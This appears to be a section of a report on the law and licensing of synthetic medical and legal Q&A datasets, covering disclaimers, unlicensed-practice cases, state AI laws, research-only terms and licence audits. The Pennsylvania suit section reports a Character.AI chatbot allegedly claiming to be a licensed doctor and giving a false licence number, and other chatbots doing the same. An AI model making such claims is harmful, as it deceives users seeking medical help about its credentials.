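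A warning specific to the question would probably help more than a general one, because it can tell readers what to check and what to do. For the child who had swallowed a penny, a useful answer would tell the parent to go to hospital at once if the object might be a button battery. Denecke and Gabarron also recommend warnings tied to symptoms, though they did not test them against general ones. Such warnings have to be correct, so they need accuracy checks and expert attention that a standard disclaimer does not.

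### What counts as unlicensed practice

Each US state decides who may practise medicine or law there. State laws generally forbid unlicensed people to claim to hold a licence or to do work that requires one, such as diagnosing a patient's illness or applying the law to a client's dispute. A disclaimer mainly helps with the first prohibition. Someone who says "I am not a doctor" has not claimed to be one, but may still be practising medicine if they go on to diagnose and prescribe.

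Courts also distinguish advice to a particular person from information for the public. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions by Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer. It adopted the reasoning that Dacey had no personal relationship with his readers and did not advise any of them individually.

Interactive software is harder to classify. Quicken Family Lawyer asked users questions and helped them complete legal documents. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling it was unauthorised practice of law, although the program included a statement that it could not decide which form suited a user's situation. The Texas legislature quickly changed the law so that the practice of law no longer includes publishing books, forms, software or similar products that state clearly and conspicuously that they are not a substitute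 for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban on the program.

The kind of notice that failed under the old Texas law would succeed under the new one. Whether a disclaimer is legally sufficient depends on the state, the profession and what the product does.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania is testing how these rules apply to chatbots. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies in the Commonwealth Court. The company runs Character.AI, where users create AI characters and talk to them. According to Fortune (2026), the state wants the court to order the company to stop its chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery".

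The complaint centres on Emilie, a user-created character. According to the law firm Troutman's (2026) summary of the state's account, an investigator told Emilie about feeling sad, tired and unmotivated. Emilie allegedly mentioned depression, offered to book a mental health assessment and said it was authorised to prescribe medication. It allegedly also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to be licensed in the UK and Pennsylvania. Another law firm, Dechert, notes the allegation that Emilie gave a false licence number when asked directly about a Pennsylvania licence. The state counted about 45,500 user interactions with the character by mid-April 2026.

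These are allegations in a complaint, not court findings. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced it was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before it decides the case.

Character.AI says publicly that its characters are fictional and exist for entertainment, that every chat carries a notice saying so, and that it adds further warnings against relying on characters for professional advice. The company is relying partly on these disclaimers, and the case could show how much they count when the chatbot contradicts them. A general notice that a character is fictional might satisfy someone playing a game, but it is less convincing when the user asks whether the character really has a licence and gets a licence number in reply.

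The notice also addresses only part of the state's case. Troutman describes accusations that the company practised medicine without authorisation and that it represented that it held a licence. Even if a court accepted that the notice prevented deception, it would still have to decide whether assessing a user's symptoms was medical practice and whether the company is responsible for a character that one of its users designed.

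In a test by reporters, chatbots on five sites other than Character.AI also gave false licence numbers. Synthetic data could encourage such claims, because some medical datasets describe the model as a professional doctor and some generated legal answers begin "As a lawyer". The Pennsylvania suit, however, concerns a chatbot's statements to users, not its training data.

### Disputes over legal advice

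The closest legal equivalent is a suit that the insurer Nippon Life brought against OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman who tried to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. It wants compensation for the cost of responding to her filings. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit. Because the plaintiff is the user's opponent, a notice warning the user might not be a defence to its claim.

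Earlier disputes over DoNotPay, which advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", ended without deciding what counts as practising law. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting the allegations. The final order, issued in 2025, forbids the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. A law firm had separately accused DoNotPay of unauthorised practice of law, but a federal judge dismissed that suit in 2023 because the firm had not shown that it was injured.

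The DoNotPay order is based on advertising rules, which can make a company liable for an unsupported claim even if no customer received bad advice. A small-print disclaimer is a weak defence when the company promises a lawyer in its main advertisement.

### State laws on AI that claims a licence

Some states have passed laws that deal with AI directly, so officials don't have to rely only on older rules about unlicensed people. California already prohibited people from using titles and phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence. Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026, extends those prohibitions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or operation. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it. The law does not prevent a chatbot from giving health information, and it does not cover claims to be a lawyer.

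Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025, when it forbade anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Offering a chatbot that provides therapy could break this law even if the chatbot truthfully says it is not a therapist. Nevada passed a law the same year that prohibits AI providers both from representing that their systems can provide professional mental health care and from offering systems designed to provide it.

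A disclaimer is therefore more useful under a law like California's, which covers what the system implies about itself, than under one like Illinois's, which covers the service it provides. Even in California, the disclaimer would have to be consistent with everything else the system tells the user. For example, a chatbot gives conflicting messages if it introduces itself as "Dr Emilie" and then adds a line about being an AI.

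### Whether the law reaches a dataset's publisher

None of these cases or state laws is directed at someone who only publishes a dataset. The defendants in the AI cases ran services that dealt with users, and California's law applies to those who develop or deploy AI systems. A publisher of question-answer pairs doesn't converse with anyone or learn the facts of a reader's case, so in that respect a dataset is more like Dacey's book than like Emilie.

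Some of the rules would probably protect the publisher. The publisher of a legal dataset with a clear and conspicuous notice has a good argument that the dataset falls within the Texas exception for written materials and similar products. The Illinois law exempts educational and self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. The wording of a notice or description could therefore affect the publisher's legal position in these two states, even if few readers see it.

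An injured reader might instead sue for compensation, but an American court has rejected a similar claim over a book. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both later needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book and the publisher had no duty to check its accuracy.

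A court might treat synthetic data differently from the book in the mushroom case, because that book's publisher had not written it, whereas a dataset's publisher often chose the model and wrote the prompts that produced the errors. A developer may also promote a dataset for building medical chatbots, which makes it easier to foresee that patients will receive the answers. Other countries have their own rules on licensing and liability.

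The publisher's legal position also changes if it does more than publish the dataset. A team that fine-tunes a model on its own dataset and offers the model to patients is developing and deploying an AI system, so the California law could apply to it. A website that displays the question-answer pairs under invented doctors' names is presenting fictional people as licensed doctors, and a disclaimer at the foot of the page would be unlikely to excuse that.

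## Do research-only terms keep the data out of products?

Publishers of synthetic medical and legal data often release it for research only, hoping that nobody will build a product for patients or clients on unchecked answers. These terms discourage some companies, mainly careful ones, but they don't reliably keep the data out of products, because developers rarely pass the terms on and courts have hardly tested them. Regulators also judge a medical product by its purpose, regardless of any research-only terms on its training data.

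### How the practice began

The practice goes back largely to two releases in the spring of 2023. For Alpaca, a Stanford team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write about 52,000 instructions with answers, then used them to fine-tune LLaMA, a model that Meta had made available to researchers. The team said it restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures for general use.

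ChatDoctor, a medical model, followed within weeks. Its developers also started from LLaMA and fine-tuned it on Alpaca's data, then on about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors. They prohibited both commercial and clinical use, again partly because of LLaMA's licence, but also because the model was not licensed for healthcare purposes and they could not guarantee correct diagnoses.

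Some of these reasons concern safety, but others are restrictions that the developers inherited from the models they used. Inherited restrictions no longer apply when a developer switches to a model with looser terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model that generated the MeditronFO pairs, under Apache 2.0. This licence allows almost any use, including commercial use, if reusers keep certain notices. A developer who generates medical answers with such a model can still restrict the data, but the licence doesn't require it.

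### Four ways to restrict a release

"Research only" can refer to several arrangements, which restrict different things and bind people to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Example | What it restricts | What a reuser must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial licence | Alpaca's dataset | Use intended mainly for commercial gain | Follow the licence |
| Behavioural-use licence | The Stable Diffusion image generator | Listed uses, including medical advice | Follow the licence and impose the same limits on later users |
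| Intended-use statement | MIRIAD's dataset card | Clinical decisions, and anything beyond research and education | Unclear, since the statement may not be binding |
| Gated access | CLAUSE, the set of flawed contracts by Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Any use the publisher turns down | Apply and state a purpose |

A non-commercial licence is poorly suited to preventing bad advice because it restricts commercial use, not advice. A charity could arguably use the data to build a free chatbot for patients, while a company might have to avoid it even for a product that never gives advice.

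A behavioural-use licence can restrict medical or legal advice directly. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". It also treats a model trained on Stable Diffusion's synthetic output as a derivative, so on paper the ban applies to that model too. The licence has no matching ban on legal advice. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 2 covers both professions by forbidding "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", which might still allow a licensed doctor or lawyer to use the model at work.

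Developers also change their minds about these licences. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. The paper suggests that developers care about how people use their models but are unsure what behavioural-use clauses achieve, since nobody has standardised them or tested them in court.

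An intended-use statement explains what the publisher made the data for. For example, LegalBench, a 2023 collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks prepared mostly by people rather than models, states that its purpose is to measure what models can do, not to decide whether they should replace lawyers. This tells a reader how to interpret a high score, but it doesn't forbid anyone to use the tasks in a legal product. Whether the licence allows that use varies by task.

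Gated access lets the publisher decide who gets the data. People who want CLAUSE must complete a form describing their research, which Roy Choudhury and colleagues use to screen for malicious intent. In the datasheet, the team prohibits commercial deployment without human oversight and the use of the deliberately flawed contracts as templates. They also warn that the benchmark is "not a source of legal advice".

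Hugging Face lets publishers require contact details and agreement to specific terms before a download, but Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that such sites don't verify the details. They suggest the procedure may be closer to "friction theatre" than to real protection. Users can also pass the files on. Meta initially limited LLaMA to approved researchers, but people quickly shared it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

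Hugging Face's staff faced this problem in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist forum. They considered keeping it available for research, but wrote that they could not find a licence or gate that would ensure others used it only for research. They eventually blocked all access to it.

### MIRIAD's conflicting terms

The terms of MIRIAD, a medical dataset, are unclear on commercial use. Zheng and colleagues release it under ODC-By, an open data licence that permits commercial reuse if the source is credited. They chose this licence because the collection of research papers behind MIRIAD has the same one. Yet they state on the dataset's card that they supply it "exclusively for academic research and educational exploration", that no regulator has reviewed the data, and that people must not use it to make clinical decisions.

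A university that studies retrieval complies with both the licence and the statement, but a company that sells a search tool for medical literature complies only with the licence, even if the tool never advises a patient. The company could argue that the licence is the legal agreement and the statement is only guidance. Zheng and colleagues could reply that anyone who downloads the data can see the limit. Neither argument is clearly right. A buyer or an automated tool that checks only the licence would treat commercial use as allowed.

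OpenAI's terms may also restrict reuse, because GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs. Zheng and colleagues make the release subject to those terms "to the extent that they may be applicable". MIRIAD's pages describe the terms inconsistently. One page says they forbid using the output for medical diagnosis or for decisions about real individuals, while another says only that they address medical use. A careful reuser would have to read OpenAI's terms and work out which version applies to text generated years earlier.

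Developers of other datasets also need to check the generating model's licence. Most commercial AI services forbid customers to train competing models on their output, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which advises checking that licence as carefully as the licence of any human-written data. But a ban on competing models protects the AI company's business, not patients. A clinic's appointment chatbot could give bad medical answers without competing with OpenAI, so the ban might not cover it.

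### How licences fare when developers reuse data

In *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), researchers at Queen's University in Canada measured what happens to licences after release. They traced 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset on Hugging Face, a model trained on it and an application on the code-sharing site GitHub that runs the model. They linked datasets to models using information that model developers publish. They found applications by searching GitHub for each model's name, then analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it.

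The team next compared the licences declared for each dataset, model and application, and sorted them into categories by what they require. Permissive licences require little more than credit and notices. Copyleft and share-alike licences require derived works to keep the same terms. Most research-only and behavioural-use terms fall into two other categories, Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or modification and licences written specially for machine learning.

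In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no recognisable licence. For example, an application called ai-gradio runs a model whose licence forbids commercial use, but it has no declared licence of its own, so a company that reused the application would see no sign of the restriction.

The other 87,639 chains had a declared licence at every step. When the dataset had a permissive licence, the application also had one in 95.1% of cases. For every category with stronger obligations, the figure was below 7%. Machine-learning licences mostly disappeared at the last step. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped its restrictions. Restrictions can also be lost earlier. The licence for the wukong100m dataset forbids commercial use and derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it has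 a licence of that kind.

These figures suggest that a dataset's licence has little influence on the licence an application's developer chooses. About nine in ten licences that the same team found in applications in 2025 were permissive. If developers chose a popular licence without looking at the dataset's, permissive terms would appear to survive about 90% of the time and other terms only rarely. The results are close to that pattern, so they don't show that developers respect permissive licences and ignore the rest.

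A changed licence label also isn't always a breach. Many programs download the model from Hugging Face when they run, so the developer may not be redistributing it, and users can still find the original licence there. Jewitt and colleagues tracked only labels, not the full legal text, and some labels may be wrong.

The study has other limits that matter more for medical and legal data. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare what data they were trained on, and the study had to leave out the rest. It concentrated on popular models and on public code, much of which is probably not commercial. It doesn't cover the closed commercial products that research-only terms are meant to prevent, or report separate results for medicine or law. The method also relies on licence labels, so it would probably class MIRIAD as permissive despite the research-only statement on MIRIAD's dataset card, and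 never detect a violation of the dataset's intended use.

### How many reuses break the rules?

In the team's earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two licences were compatible in each of 362,424 links between a model and an application. They found conflicts in 35.5% of the links. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the application put a permissive licence on top of a machine-learning licence.

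The rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The team applied two other sets of compatibility rules to the same links, one from the European Commission's licensing tool and one from an earlier study of AI models in software.

| Link | Conflicts under the team's rules | Under the European Commission's rules | Under the earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
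| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The European rules were written for ordinary software and ignore bans on particular uses, so 3.2% is probably too low. The team's own rules require applications to include the original terms of a machine-learning licence, and treat a missing label as a failure to include them. That is a reasonable reading of many such licences, but it doesn't mean that 35.5% of the applications were used in ways the licences forbid, because an application that leaves out a ban on medical advice might only ever write computer code.

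The audit's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. If someone has trained a permissively licensed model on non-commercial data, changing the model's licence doesn't remove the restriction on the data. The developer would need different data or permission to use this data commercially.

Even light licence obligations often go unmet. A permissive licence usually requires anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had one of three common permissive licences. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Where a dataset did provide the text and a notice, 27.6% of the models trained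 on it kept the notice. Only 5.8% of applications kept a model's notice.

Keeping a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't restrict the developer, yet few developers do it. They are therefore unlikely to pass on a statement that limits what they and their customers may do, especially when no licence requires them to.

### What happens to the card when someone copies a dataset

The audits follow datasets into models and applications but not into copies uploaded under another name, so they don't show how often those copies keep the original dataset card. The data's format makes the card easy to lose. Each row of MIRIAD has 11 fields, including the question, the answer, a link to the source paper, its year and the medical specialty, but none for the licence or intended use.

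The closest evidence concerns models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared models with the versions others derived from them. Licences tended to change from restrictive or commercial to permissive or copyleft, sometimes contrary to the original terms. Descriptions also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. About a third of all models had no description page.

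Unlike someone who copies a dataset, the developer of a derived model has changed something and may have good reasons to write a new description. But in both cases, the warning remains only if that person chooses to keep it, with no obvious benefit to themselves. MIRIAD's link to the source paper is more likely to be kept, because it is stored in each row and is useful to anyone who builds a search system.

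### Would a court enforce the terms?

A publisher who discovers a violation may have little basis for a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many terms attached to AI models and their output may be unenforceable in the United States. A copyright licence permits something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in the material, people don't need permission to copy it, so the publisher can't use copyright to enforce the licence's conditions. Henderson and Lemley think that nobody owns a copyright in most AI output.

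The argument applies especially to synthetic question-answer pairs, which are AI output. Zheng and colleagues state that they own MIRIAD's generated text under OpenAI's terms. Those terms can settle whether they or OpenAI hold any rights that exist, but can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

The publisher could instead claim that the user broke a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If one user accepts a dataset's terms and posts the rows on another site, a company that finds them there has not agreed to those terms. Henderson and Lemley also think US laws against computer misuse and against bypassing copyright protection are of limited help.

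They found that, by December 2024, no model developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, although companies had suspended some accounts. Developers had had obvious opportunities to sue. Almost all licences for openly available image generators would forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, yet many users had made them. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that produced such images, but to enforce the law rather than a developer's licence.

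Henderson and Lemley write mainly about AI models and their output, so publishers of datasets may be in a stronger position than this argument suggests. A dataset can also include questions written by clinicians, an original selection of material or passages from copyrighted documents. The more human work it contains, the more its publisher may have to protect. Courts do enforce licences for works that people wrote. Jewitt and colleagues note that in 2023 a court in Milan treated commercial distribution of software as copyright infringement because the distributor had not complied with a permissive licence.

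Even a valid claim is hard to prove when a company has fine-tuned a private model on the data and does not have to disclose that it did. Small research groups also rarely have the money for a lawsuit.

Henderson and Lemley argue against enforcing some of these terms because broad restrictions can discourage honest research and competition, and give companies control over material they don't own. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those for everyone. A law against chatbots that claim a medical licence, for example, applies to a company whether or not it saw a dataset's terms.

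### What "research only" changes for regulators

To a medical regulator, a product's purpose matters more than the licence of its training data. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating patients. Regulators look for that intention in the label, the instructions and the advertising. MIRIAD's publishers state no such purpose for the dataset, and they help make this clear by saying that nobody should consider it "a certified medical device".

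The research-only statement on MIRIAD's dataset card does not carry over to someone else's product. A company that trains a chatbot on MIRIAD and advertises it for diagnosing rashes has given the chatbot a medical purpose of its own. The chatbot must meet the rules for medical devices, even though the data was for research. Under those rules, the company can still seek approval despite the card, but it would have to show that its product is safe and performs as intended, which is much harder than complying with the statement.

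A research label also fails if the publisher's behaviour contradicts it. In its guidance on software, the British medical regulator rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not a medical device" when the product's labelling or advertising makes medical claims. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly considers how a company sells and supports a laboratory test labelled "for research use only", as well as the label itself, according to its 2013 guidance. By analogy, a developer who releases a medical model "for research" but promotes it to clinics would get little protection from that label.

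The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that fine-tunes a model on MIRIAD to study how models make things up could rely on this exemption. A company that offers the same model to patients could not, because the exemption depends on the model's purpose, not the source of its data.

The Act regulates AI systems and models, so publishing a dataset does not by itself make someone subject to it, but the Act can still affect how companies use the data. As adopted, it classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must use training data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose. A company that trained such a system on MIRIAD would therefore need to examine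 the dataset's quality, whatever filtering Zheng and colleagues had done.

Legal products face fewer such checks. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not chatbots that advise tenants or employees about their rights. A research-only statement on a legal dataset may therefore be one of the few warnings a company sees before it builds such a product.

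Research-only terms can even leave model publishers with more regulatory duties. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify as open-source. A publisher who adds the restriction for safety could lose the exemption, although most small medical models are probably too specialised for those duties to apply.

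### Why publishers still use them

The best argument for research-only terms is that some companies obey them. Databricks, a US software company, trained the first version of its Dolly model on Alpaca's synthetic data in March 2023. OpenAI's ban on competing models prevented it from offering that version for commercial use, so it had more than 5,000 employees write about 15,000 new instructions and answers to replace the synthetic data, and released Dolly 2.0 in April.

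Databricks was a large company with a reputation to protect and employees who could produce replacement data. A small start-up might have used Alpaca's data without disclosing it. Also, the restriction that mattered was meant to protect OpenAI from competitors, not to address the Stanford team's safety concerns.

A publisher can also remove a restriction when it becomes inconvenient. Dolma, a large text dataset for training language models, first had a licence with behavioural restrictions. Its publisher then switched to ODC-By. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, this made it possible to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. The developers evidently thought the original terms limited what they could do, so the terms were dropped.

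The audits can't measure this deterrent effect, and nobody knows how large it is. They trace chains from dataset to application, so they show how often reusers drop the terms, but they miss any company that read the terms and decided to use something else.

Terms can also influence what developers consider acceptable, even if no court would enforce them. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a guide for developers of AI models, accepts that licences with use restrictions may stop some companies from using a model for unsuitable purposes, but recommends viewing them as a way to establish norms, not as binding contracts. It also mentions the criticism that such licences create difficulties for people with good intentions. For example, a hospital researcher may spend weeks asking whether a study counts as clinical use, even though someone running a fake medical site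 would ignore the restriction.

Finally, a licence can give a hosting site a reason to remove material. Gorwa and Veale explain that licences fit the procedures sites already use for copyright complaints, in which the owner reports a violation and the site takes the material down. This works best when the violation is obvious. A ban on medical advice would be harder to apply, because the site would have to decide whether a health chatbot gives advice or general information. Gorwa and Veale also warn that licences can provide a pretext for removing legitimate work. Hugging Face cited a licence when it took down satirical singing models of China's president, Xi Jinping.

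A takedown can come too late to keep data out of products. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT licence that the copyright holders had never granted. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, but developers had already trained LLaMA and other models on it.

Takedowns are more useful against direct copying. If a website displayed synthetic answers under the names of invented doctors, a publisher with a non-commercial or behavioural-use licence could report the violation to the site's host, which might act before a court decided who owns the text. MIRIAD's publishers would have much weaker grounds, because their licence allows commercial display as long as the website credits the dataset. They could rely only on the intended-use statement.
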